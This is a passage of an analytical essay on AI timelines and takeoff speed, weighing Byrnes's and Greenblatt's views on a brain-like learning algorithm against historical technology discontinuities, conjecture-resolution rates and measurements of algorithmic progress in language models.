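The difference comes from how LLMs learn. Imitating human text gave them useful abilities early, but Byrnes thinks it also limits them to roughly what humans already know. The new method would start without those abilities and have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. A program that can reach human level this way can keep improving. Byrnes points to the children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created a new sign language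 with its own grammar. He doubts that an LLM trained without any grammatical text would ever produce grammatical text.

Faster chips, more artificial neurons and many copies that share what they learn would take such a system far past human level. If developers got stuck on a detail, they could look for the answer in about 100,000 papers on how the brain works. He therefore estimates zero to two calendar years, and at the low end a single training run could reach both levels in the same week.

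This is in effect his estimate of the warning time. He expects that until about two years before superintelligence, the method will have roughly the standing that probabilistic programming has today, as a branch of AI with a few niche uses, some enthusiasts and little attention from anyone else. He also doubts that anyone will release an early version as a product, because the engineers of a cheap method wouldn't need revenue to pay for data centres and would gain more from improving the method than from selling it.

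### Why it could arrive more slowly

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply. He expects companies to run an inefficient early version of the new algorithm on huge clusters before anyone has an efficient one. He doesn't think an algorithm will be quick to develop just because it can be described briefly, since a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but they still took many years of work to reach their present level.

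Greenblatt imagines an early version that needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts. On the estimate above, that is $3\times10^{26}$ FLOP, which is expensive but possible for a large company. Matching the brain's efficiency would then take a lot more research. He therefore expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a graphics card.

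He also expects developers to have the new method imitate human data, as LLMs do, so that it becomes useful earlier. Byrnes answers that imitation would be a hindrance. In his example, when Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, and a reflex to repeat his words in similar situations would only hinder her. Greenblatt replies that the brain's algorithm doesn't have to use imitation, as long as developers find some way to benefit from human data.

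Greenblatt's position is stronger here. Byrnes describes how a person learns, but nobody has to build a copy of a person, and a company with a promising new method and a huge amount of text will try to use both. Byrnes can answer that if the combination is no better than an LLM, it doesn't meet his threshold of doing something impressive that LLMs can't, so the two years haven't started. But he would still have to explain what happens if the combination is slightly better than an LLM at first, then better again a year later.

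Go programs took many years to get through the range of human ability, and imitating human players helped. Byrnes compares the programs before AlphaGo to LLMs, and AlphaGo and its successors to the new paradigm. Greenblatt notes that this comparison implies LLMs will do a large share of human work before the new method overtakes them, which is very different from the "brain in a basement" scenario.

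He also estimated how much compute it takes to cross the range of human ability. He concluded from published training curves that ten times the compute raised a program's Go ability by two to four human standard deviations. A skilled player is about two standard deviations above the median player, and a strongly superhuman program is about 7.5 above. For AI in general, he expects each tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of top experts. The table shows how long closing the gap of 5.5 standard deviations between the skilled player and the superhuman program would take at each rate if compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, as it has for notable models.

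| Improvement from ten times the compute | Compute needed to cross the gap | Time at 4.1-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times | 2 years |
| 2 standard deviations | 560 times | 4.5 years |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000 times | 7.5 years |

These times apply only if the method already uses all the compute its developers can get. If it first reaches the level of a skilled person on ten chips, even 38,000 times as much compute would take 380,000 chips, which would need a very large data centre but no new technology. A company could then cross the whole gap within months. The disagreement about speed therefore depends largely on Byrnes's guess about compute, the least supported number in his argument.

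Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group has powerful AI. This scenario is much narrower than Byrnes's prediction, which allows up to two years. But Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance that AI makes a sudden jump equal to at least two years of progress before it can fully automate AI research, and he thinks people who work on AI safety somewhat underrate that possibility.

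### Insights, content and gradual change

The two men are continuing a debate that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson held on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into how minds work could let a small project overtake the rest of the world. Hanson thought that insights of that size are rare and that a capable mind depends mainly on content, the huge number of facts, skills and small tricks it has picked up. Many people have to build that content, and they can trade it, so he expected progress to be spread across an economy. He praised the staff of Cyc, who had been entering common-sense facts into a database by hand since 1984, for taking the need for content seriously.

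LLMs partly support each of them. Hanson was right that a capable system would need an enormous amount of content, but a fairly simple algorithm absorbed it from the web, and hand-entered databases never came close. Byrnes would add that people don't start with the content either, and they learn new trades without any redesign of the brain. His AGI wouldn't know everything at first, but it could study a subject for a day and outperform the experts. Hanson's argument would still apply if most of what experts know comes from slow experience rather than reading.

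Christiano restated the gradual view in *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the economy. He therefore predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times today's rate, so people would notice.

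Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021. Yudkowsky agreed that weaker versions come first but not that they have to be useful. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started up in Chicago, the pile was nearly a working reactor but produced almost no power. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but these weren't just slightly slower aeroplanes. The reactor is a fair example of a sharp threshold, because physicists know exactly that each fission has to cause, on average, at least one more. No one has identified a comparable threshold for learning. Byrnes's best candidate is the point where a system can add to its own knowledge without people to imitate, but a system might well do that badly before it does it well.

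Greenblatt argues that the large sums already invested in LLMs are also evidence for the gradual view, because that view predicted heavy spending before AI became extremely powerful and Yudkowsky's didn't. He puts the strength of this evidence at about two to one, which would only lower someone's confidence in a sudden arrival from 90% to 82%.

### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes also addresses another objection, suggested by Christiano's outlook, that a much better learning algorithm would be worth a fortune, so somebody would probably have found it by now if it existed. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in the history of technology. But he points out that mathematicians still haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite the prospect of a million-dollar prize and lasting fame. The proof needn't be complicated, because many proofs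 look elegant once found. Researchers were also confused for decades about causal inference, the problem of working out what causes what from data, before Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework.

These examples answer the objection, but they also suggest a much longer wait than Byrnes expects. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and is still unproven. About one in 170 famous conjectures is resolved each year. If finding the missing algorithm were as hard as resolving a typical one, the median wait would be about 118 years, and the chance of finding it within 25 years would be 14%. AI researchers have advantages over mathematicians, such as a working brain to study and quick experiments. But someone who uses the Riemann hypothesis to explain why the algorithm is still missing can expect it by 2050 only if those advantages are very large.

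### Five to 25 years

In June 2025, Byrnes put the breakthrough "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or between 2030 and 2050, though he says that nobody really knows. To people who think this is too early, he replies that LLMs went from nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, even though companies had to build huge data centres and train thousands of specialists, and that all of deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. To people who think it is too late, he replies that 2050 isn't far enough away to be confident that somebody will have solved the problem by then. From what he knows of current research, he also doubts that anyone will succeed in under five years. He doesn't expect LLMs to speed up the search much more than earlier research tools did. If they did, his estimate would be too late.

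The examples from 2018 and 2012 show how quickly people can develop an idea once they have it, but not how soon they will have the next one. The transformer already existed in 2018, and researchers had been training networks with several layers since the 1980s. To estimate when the next idea will come, he relies on his own reading of neuroscience. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, he judged that scientists could plausibly work out the brain's learning subsystem well enough within a decade or two, though it might take longer, and thought the same about the steering subsystem. That is an informed opinion from someone who has studied the question for years, but other people can't easily check it.

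A commenter gave an argument for a short wait that doesn't depend on any judgment about neuroscience. Only recently have many groups been able to afford experiments that use as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. That amount, $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP, cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. If AGI becomes possible around when such experiments are routine, it is likely to arrive in the next decade. Still, on this argument alone, the commenter put the probability of AGI within ten years at no more than about 25%. Someone else asked why a human lifetime should be the right comparison, when evolution needed vastly more computation to produce the brain.

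This argument is weaker if Byrnes's guess about the graphics card is right. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP, fifteen times what Byrnes thinks a human-level AI needs. By his estimate, large laboratories have had enough compute for at least six years and have lacked only the idea. The recent fall in prices would then let more people look for the idea, but it wouldn't remove an obstacle that had held everyone up.

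### The case for a much longer wait

One reader replied to Byrnes that neuroscience is "a pretty old field" and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. Decades of work and billions of dollars have gone into the problem. Santiago Ramón y Cajal was drawing the cells of the cortex around 1900, and Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that the whole cortex runs a common algorithm. Byrnes himself says that there are dozens of contradictory theories of what the cortex's six layers do, and that the simulations built on them are toys with no practical use.

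The Lindy rule gives a rough forecast from this record. If we count from Mountcastle's proposal, 48 years ago, the median wait is another 48 years, and the chance that the answer comes between 5 and 25 years from now is about 25%. If we count from Cajal's drawings, the median wait is about 126 years and the chance falls to 13%. Both starting dates are debatable, and the rule ignores better instruments and a much larger field. Still, neither calculation makes 5 to 25 years the most likely outcome, and both give a substantial chance of a wait of a century or more.

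The brain could also be harder to copy than its uniform appearance suggests. Regions with similar layers can still differ in important ways, and the brain may have hundreds of innate training signals. Biologists mapped a worm's wiring, but attempts to simulate the worm failed, which shows how little a wiring diagram explains. However, an engineer needs only the principle of learning, not an exact simulation.

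An existence proof doesn't show when a breakthrough will come, either. People could always see from birds that heavy bodies can fly, but they took thousands of years to manage it themselves. Light engines and careful experiments with wings finally helped them do it, without a complete account of how birds fly. The cortex likewise makes it hard to argue that a breakthrough in learning algorithms will never come, but it's compatible with a wait of ten years or two hundred. A forecast of centuries, though, requires believing that many ideas are missing, or that far more researchers and compute will hardly speed up the search.

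### What would separate the two pictures

Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about what people will see in the last few years before superintelligence. If Greenblatt is right, people will see a new learning method do paid intellectual work that LLMs can't do. It will be very expensive and clearly worse at the work than human experts, but it will improve from year to year. If this stage lasted much more than two years, Byrnes's estimate of the warning time would be wrong. If Byrnes is right, nobody will see this stage, and his view could look unconfirmed until it was too late to prepare. The absence of such a system therefore shouldn't reassure anyone.

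Christiano, in *paulfchristiano's Shortform*, proposed distinguishing the fast and slow views by how much money general AI earns before it takes off. The fast view ranges from $10 million, which corresponds to ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, which is just short of the slow view. LLMs passed $10 million long ago. But Byrnes expects LLMs to earn a great deal and then lose out to a different method, so testing his claim requires counting only the new method's earnings.

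Compute would give an earlier indication than revenue. When somebody first demonstrates a method that learns as flexibly as a person, even in a narrow setting, the most informative number in the paper will be how many chips it needed. If it needed ten, a large company could run it with tens of thousands of times as much compute almost immediately, but if it needed a hundred thousand, no company could increase the compute even a hundredfold without years of building.

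## What the history of technology shows

We can't predict the date of the breakthrough from the brain, but we have dated records of how ideas in other fields became working machines. These records show how often a single advance far exceeds earlier progress, and how long inventors took to turn an idea into something that worked. They are less useful for estimating how long it takes someone to come up with the idea, although mathematics provides some data on that.

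### Measuring a jump in years

*Discontinuous progress investigation*, which the research group AI Impacts published in 2015 and updated until 2020, counts sudden jumps in past technologies to help predict what AI might do. According to the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, it asked people online for technologies that might have improved abruptly, offered a bounty for good examples, and collected about ninety. It then looked for quantities with a usable record, such as the weight of cotton that one worker could clean in a day, and finished with 38 trends.

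The size of a jump is the number of years by which it came early. If a quantity was growing by $r$ units a year, and it rose from $x_0$ in year $t_0$ to $x_1$ in year $t_1$, the jump is

$$D=\frac{x_1-x_0}{r}-(t_1-t_0)$$

Suppose the quantity stood at 600 five years ago, was growing by two units a year, and now stands at 800. At that rate, the 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. For quantities that grow by a steady percentage, the same calculation works with logarithms.

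AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years and called those of more than a hundred large. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point fell well outside any reasonable continuation of it. No jump in the number of books produced passed this test, for example, because the record has only one or two points per century, and points that sparse can easily fall a hundred years off their own trend line.

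| | Jumps | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| More than a hundred years | 39 | 15 |
| Robust, ten years or more | 20 | 16 |
| Robust, more than a hundred years | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of 1918, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987. Five more events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years.

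### The flight of 1919

In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a converted bomber at an average of 106 knots. The previous record for average speed across the Atlantic was about 26 knots, set by an ocean liner in 1909. AI Impacts estimates that the flight was 351 years ahead of the previous trend, which implies that liners had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year. At that rate, the 80-knot increase would have taken about 360 years instead of ten.

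The result depends on the choice of curve. Between 1884, when the liner Oregon averaged 18.6 knots, and 1909, the record grew by about 1.3% a year. If we extend that growth rate instead of a straight line, the same flight comes out only about 95 years early and just misses the category of large jumps. The choice matters even more for the Great Eastern, which was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that bends upwards more steeply and fits the earlier ships better.

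Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains why the aeroplane was so far ahead of the trend in ocean-crossing speeds. The Wright brothers' first machine of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the 1909 liner. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have beaten the trend by only about six years. But aeroplanes couldn't cross until 1919, when they were several times faster, so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared in the record of crossing speeds all at once.

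The first intercontinental missile is a purer example of the same thing. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aeroplane in the record before it flew at 288 knots. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the jump would have equalled less than a century of progress at the previous rate only if the missile had flown at under 2,314 knots, which is too slow to cross the ocean. Grace thinks someone who had followed the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted the jump.

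### How often jumps happen

AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 32% of the trends, but it had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. It therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Some records cover only a short period and may miss earlier jumps, which would make the figures too low, but this bias is probably smaller.

Nuño Sempere's *a prior for technological discontinuities* reduces the selection problem by starting from a Wikipedia list of 50 technologies, compiled by editors who presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He briefly researched each one and judged that 12 had seen a big jump. He guessed that a third of these, or 8% of the list, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That fraction looks about right, since AI Impacts had already studied eight of the technologies that he thought had definitely or possibly seen a jump, and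 had confirmed three. Sempere thinks the test is too strict, though, because it leaves out the fall in book prices after printing was invented.

In the average trend AI Impacts studied, large, robust jumps supplied 14% of all progress. A trend had such a jump only about once in a thousand years, and by that measure one in the next 25 years looks very unlikely. For AGI, the share of progress matters more than the frequency, because AGI is a level of ability that AI will reach either gradually or in a jump. If AI were an average member of this collection, the chance that it would reach AGI in a jump rather than gradually would be about one in seven. The true figure is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose these trends for their jumps.

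Jumps of this size are also much bigger than anybody in the debate about AI needs for their argument. At 4.1-fold a year, training compute grows more than a million-fold in ten years. A new algorithm would have to cut the compute needed for training by that much to count as even a moderate jump. The algorithm that Byrnes expects would cut it by a factor of a thousand, which equals about five years of growth. AI Impacts' method would therefore leave out what might be the most important invention in history.

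### What the jumps had in common

Most of the ten events needed no new scientific idea. Isambard Kingdom Brunel seems to have built the Great Eastern because he liked the thought of an enormous ship, and it ran at a loss for years. The German army gave up accuracy and explosive power for range in the Paris Gun because it wanted to frighten Parisians. Only nuclear weapons and the superconductor clearly came from new basic science. The bridge may be a third case, since its designer relied on an unconfirmed theory of how stiff a long span has to be.

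Jumps were also much more common in side features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures close to its main purpose. AI Impacts counted 4.6 jumps per trend for product features and 0.7 for everything else. A feature can jump whenever somebody decides to pay for it, but many people are already working on the main purpose and use up the easy gains as they find them. AI's main purpose is to do useful intellectual work, so this pattern is a reason to expect gradual progress in AI. It also fits Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version usually comes first. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of ten years or more.

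The aeroplane is a better model for a new learning algorithm than the Great Eastern. A method could improve for years without beating LLMs at anything people pay for, then pass some threshold and overtake them at many tasks at once. Byrnes expects something like this. But anyone could see aeroplanes improving between 1903 and 1919, though not from the transatlantic record. So anyone who wants early warning of a new paradigm should measure how fast the alternatives to LLMs are improving, even while they are all much worse.

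A breakthrough can also appear mainly as a change in the rate of progress. After the 1987 superconductor, the highest known superconducting temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those it coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, one surprising result from a new learning method would be a reason to expect several more.

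A reader of Sempere's post doubted that such records bear on the risks of AI. He argued that progress in shipbuilding may look smooth on a graph, but it didn't look smooth to the Aztecs. This is a fair point about who gets a warning, because a trend that researchers can plot from archives years later doesn't help a government that never looked at it.

### From Rutherford's speech to a working reactor

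In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. By his own account, he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he saw how to get that power. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, every reaction could set off two more.

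Rutherford was right about the methods he knew. Physicists were firing charged particles at atoms, nearly all the particles missed, and the process consumed far more energy than it released. Neutrons reach the nucleus easily because they have no charge, but James Chadwick had discovered them only the year before. An expert who says something is out of reach is usually judging the known methods, and that judgement can be correct until somebody thinks of a new one.

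Szilard now knew exactly what property he needed but knew of no element that had it. He applied for a patent in 1934 and spent several years on candidates such as beryllium and indium, which didn't work. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium atoms in 1934 without realising it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the atoms might have broken apart, but hardly anyone pursued the idea. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann identified the fragments in December 1938, while they were looking for something else.

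Within a few months, laboratories in Paris and New York had shown that splitting uranium releases the extra neutrons. The American government's first grant for the work, in 1940, was $6,000, but the project that followed cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The first reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945.

What counts as the breakthrough determines how much of these nine years was waiting and how much was development. If it was Szilard's idea in 1933, development took all nine years. If it was the discovery of fission five years later, development took four. Either way, money and engineers could speed up only the last four years. Nobody in 1936 could have known whether the missing element would turn up in two years or fifty, and a forecaster who checked on Szilard's progress would have found none. The search for a better learning algorithm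 is harder in one respect, because researchers can't say precisely what they are looking for, as Szilard could.

### Neural networks before 2012

Neural networks took much longer to develop, for a different reason. Seppo Linnainmaa published the mathematics behind backpropagation in 1970, and a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. In the 1990s banks used a neural network to read handwritten cheques. Even so, most machine learning researchers preferred other methods until 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet competition for labelling photographs.

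AlexNet contained some new tricks, but it was recognisably the same kind of network that people had trained in the 1980s. Its designers had much more data and compute. Even if researchers in 1986 had known exactly what to build, they would have had to wait for both. AlexNet's designers trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs in less than a week, using two graphics cards made for video games. The training took about $5\times10^{17}$ FLOP. A top supercomputer of the late 1980s managed two or three billion operations a second, so it would have needed about six years, and nobody had collected the photographs.

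AlexNet was only a modest jump on its own benchmark. The winning error rate was 28% in 2010, 26% in 2011 and 16% with AlexNet in 2012. At the earlier pace, the last improvement would have taken about four years, so AlexNet came about three years early. AI Impacts also puts the jump at less than ten years of progress, and Grace notes that two years of earlier results make a very short trend. The field still changed completely within a few years, because the result persuaded people to switch methods.

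People could roughly predict when compute would become cheap from the steady improvement of chips, but nobody could have predicted the discovery of fission. If the next learning algorithm already exists and needs only more compute, most of the wait for it may be over.

### How long mathematical problems stay open

Mathematical conjectures are a useful comparison for a problem that needs an idea, because we know when each one was posed and settled. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that, among conjectures whose dates AI Impacts collected from Wikipedia, the share still open halves about every 117 years. This corresponds to one in 170 open conjectures being settled each year, the same figure that Davidson used.

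Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had settled 60. In their best fit, 1% of open conjectures are settled each year, so half are settled within 69 years. They warn against a firm conclusion because the data are sparse and the number of mathematicians has grown so much. The time also varies widely between conjectures. In a list by Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, the Adams conjecture took eight years and the Heawood conjecture took 78.

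Hisano and Sornette also applied their rate to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. They gave a 41% chance of a solution by 2024, and none came. They say they allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but 41% is the chance that a problem posed in 1971 would be solved within 53 years at a constant rate. Since the problem was still unsolved in 2012, the chance of a solution in the remaining twelve years was about 11% at that rate.

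If problems are solved at a constant rate, the expected remaining wait doesn't depend on a problem's age, whereas under the Lindy rule it grows with age. The two studies imply a 6% to 10% chance of solving a given problem within ten years, and 14% to 22% within 25. Both estimates are probably too low for new problems in general, because Wikipedia's editors tend to list conjectures that became famous by remaining unsolved, and the many that were settled within a few years rarely get a page.

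The wait for AGI also depends on whether it needs every missing idea or just one. Suppose there are ten open problems about learning, each with a one in a hundred chance of being solved in a given year. If solving any one would be enough for AGI, the median wait is seven years. If AGI needs all ten, the median is 270 years, even with people working on all of them at once.

AI may also be changing the rate of progress in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that models, with varying amounts of human help, solved over half of the problems in First Proof, a set of research-level questions. Scientific American reports that LLMs have mostly helped with the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős by searching the literature, but that in at least two cases a model found an original proof with little human input. Learning algorithms are harder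 for models to work on because testing a new one may take a great deal of compute, whereas anyone with the training can check a proof on paper.

### Can an obscure idea become AGI in seven years?

In October 2025, two people who both doubted that LLMs would become AGI argued online about how long a successor would take to develop. One claimed that even if somebody discovered the right successor soon, it was extremely unlikely to go from conception to a working AGI within seven years. The other pointed to the history of LLMs. In 2018, LLMs were a few papers, and AI couldn't pass a school science test. Seven years later, companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on LLMs, which could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who had predicted this in 2018 would have sounded absurd. The second person suggested starting from about even odds that a new paradigm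 takes seven years or less.

The sceptic answered that LLMs had not become AGI in those seven years. Even among people who thought they would, most expected it to take another two to seven years, or nine to 14 in all. The sceptic also cited the plans of two well-known researchers. LeCun published a roadmap in 2022 and said two years later that carrying it out would take at least a decade and probably much more. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also published a plan in 2022 and gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030. Neither man considered these dates reliable, and LeCun has told people to distrust anybody who promises AGI within ten years, himself included.

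Much of the disagreement disappeared once the critic explained that the seven years start after a research programme's last obscure paper. The critic agreed that getting from the first obscure paper to AGI takes much longer than that. The history of technology suggests very different lengths for the two periods.

| Starting point | First striking success | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's idea, 1933 | Reactor, 1942 | 9 |
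| Fission, 1938 | Reactor, 1942 | 4 |
| Mathematics of backpropagation, 1970 | AlexNet, 2012 | 42 |
| Famous paper on backpropagation, 1986 | AlexNet, 2012 | 26 |
| Early neural language model, 2003 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 19 |
| Transformer, 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 |

Success took four or five years from the late starting points, except for the 1986 paper, whose method needed faster computers. It took anywhere from nine to 42 years from the early ones. None of these successes was AGI, so the table shows only how long people took to get a method working impressively, and reaching AGI could take longer.

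On this evidence, "extremely unlikely" is too strong for a method that someone has already developed in obscurity for twenty years, but much more reasonable for an idea nobody has had yet. Even odds may be too generous, though, because LLMs developed unusually fast and people remember them for that reason. In the same year as the transformer, Hinton and two colleagues published a design called capsule networks, which attracted a lot of attention but did not replace existing methods.

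### What the data centres would save

Alexander expects existing data centres to make the development time short, and the history of the GPT models gives a rough idea of how short. OpenAI trained the first GPT in 2018 with about $2\times10^{19}$ FLOP, and training GPT-4 took about a million times as much.

Even a laboratory with that much compute ready would probably scale up in stages, because methods tend to fail in new ways as they get bigger. A millionfold increase is six tenfold steps. If each step took three months to run and debug, all six would take a year and a half, compared with five years for the GPT models. Making the result useful would take longer. OpenAI had GPT-3 in 2020 but didn't turn that line of models into ChatGPT until 2022, although laboratories now know much more about this stage. They can also copy a method quickly when it suits existing equipment. The Chinese company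 DeepSeek released a reasoning model comparable to o1 about four months after OpenAI first showed o1 publicly.

So two to four years is a reasonable guess for the time from a convincing small demonstration to a system as striking as ChatGPT was, provided that the method runs well on today's chips. It may not, because the chips in AI data centres are designed to multiply large tables of numbers, which is most of what a transformer does, and a method built on other operations could leave most of their computing capacity unused. General software for running jobs across many machines would carry over, but code tuned for transformers might be useless. Much of the skill of staff at AI companies is also specific to LLMs.

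The years before the demonstration would shrink much less. The critic and the sceptic both accepted that most unconventional research programmes work in obscurity, and Sutton has said that fundamental AI research outside the mainstream is hard to fund. A researcher with the right idea but only eight graphics cards gets little benefit from a data centre that is being used to train the next LLM.

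## Experiments and measurements on algorithmic progress

A researcher with eight graphics cards can recognise the right idea only if enough of its advantage appears in small tests. The best evidence on this comes from work on a broader question, whether LLMs improved through a few large ideas or many small ones. Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so a method that reaches the same level with half the compute counts as a twofold improvement. Forecasters can reasonably extend the trend if many small ideas produced the gains, but if two or three large ones did, the trend is a poor guide to when the next will come.

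### The eight-month halving time

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predict text from Wikipedia or from an older collection of mostly newspaper articles. The models weren't built to be compared, and later ones usually had better algorithms, more weights and more training text, so Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to separate the effects.

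In the formula, the prediction error $L$ of a model with $N$ weights, trained on $D$ words or word fragments, falls as either number grows:

$$L=\frac{A}{(N e^{g_N t})^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{(D e^{g_D t})^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since a reference date, and the fit determines the other letters. The exponentials make a later model's effective number of weights and amount of text larger than the actual ones. Training compute is proportional to $N\times D$, so the compute needed for a fixed error halves every $\ln 2/(g_N+g_D)$ years. The preferred fit gives a halving time of 8.4 months, so the compute needed falls by nearly a factor of three each year.

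Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best fits, which gave a slightly faster rate, and extrapolated a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. They call that extrapolation naive because they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold. The compute that developers used grew about a million-fold in the same period, so Ho and colleagues attribute more of the improvement to compute than to algorithms. The rate is also very uncertain. The conference version of their paper gives a 90% range of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, which corresponds to yearly gains of 64-fold to 1.5-fold.

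This formula assumes a steady rate of progress, so it can't show whether progress came in jumps. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of it. In a few, better algorithms changed how fast the error falls as models grow, instead of adding a gain that rises smoothly with the date. These fitted the data almost as well, so we can't tell from past results alone whether progress came from many small ideas or a few large ones.

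### Taking a modern transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the factor of 22,000 by experiment. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights and replaced one component at a time with an older version.

| Ingredient | Older version | Newer version | Compute saved by the newer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation inside each unit | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 times |
| How the model represents word order | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 times |
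| Where the model rescales its signals | After each layer's main step | Before it | 1.87 times |
| Rule for adjusting the weights | Stochastic gradient descent | AdamW | 1.67 times |

Even these modest figures overstate the combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four refinements at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, not the 3.55 times predicted from reversing each one separately. They compare reversing a single refinement to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because its other parts were designed for a different engine, so testing one part at a time exaggerates what each contributed.

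Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so the researchers relied on other people's results for those. The largest is the mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each word, which they took to be worth a factor of two. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of 10, and those from the literature less than another 10. That left a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

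The measure misses some benefits of small ideas. Several of the refinements save little calculation but stop large training runs from failing, and others make better use of the chips without changing the number of operations. Without them, nobody could have trained the biggest models. But they are refinements to a known method, and these benefits don't account for the missing factor of 220, which is a saving in calculation.

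### Ideas that are worth more at scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer accounts for most of the missing factor. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from about 8-fold in the easiest comparison to an extrapolated 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. They call an innovation scale-dependent if the factor by which it reduces the compute needed changes with the amount of compute used. The savings from such an innovation can only be stated for a specific compute budget.

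Their other example is a change in how developers divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text, rather than a new learning method. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model, so that ten times the compute meant about five times as many weights but only twice as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived, correcting the mistake reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at $10^{20}$ FLOP and about 7 at $10^{23}$. A laboratory that compared the two recipes at the smaller budget could easily have dismissed the difference as noise.

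With these two changes included, the November 2025 version of the study accounted for a factor of 6,930 between 2012 and 2023. A later revision lowered this to 3,360. The small refinements and the mixture of experts contribute a factor of only about 2.7. The two scale-dependent changes contribute the remaining factor of about 1,260, which is 10.3 of the 11.7 doublings, or 88%.

One such idea can easily look like steady progress. Suppose everybody had switched to transformers in 2017 and then only bought more chips. Each year's models would beat an LSTM by a larger factor than the last year's, so a historian who compared them with LSTMs would record continual improvement in algorithms. The November version puts this apparent progress at about 63% a year, although there would be no progress when measured against the transformer.

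This also explains why Ho and colleagues attributed so little progress to the transformer. They estimated that it was worth a factor of 7.2, about a fifth of all algorithmic progress when counted in doublings. They modeled its advantage as almost fixed, so the part that grew with compute was counted in the yearly trend.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses figures from the November version to compare progress with growing and fixed compute. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithms improved by a factor of 21,400 if compute grows as it actually did, but only by a factor of 155 if every training run stays at $10^{18}$ FLOP. That lengthens the halving time from 7 months to about 13. Nearly all of the 155 comes from the switch to transformers.

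### How firm the result is

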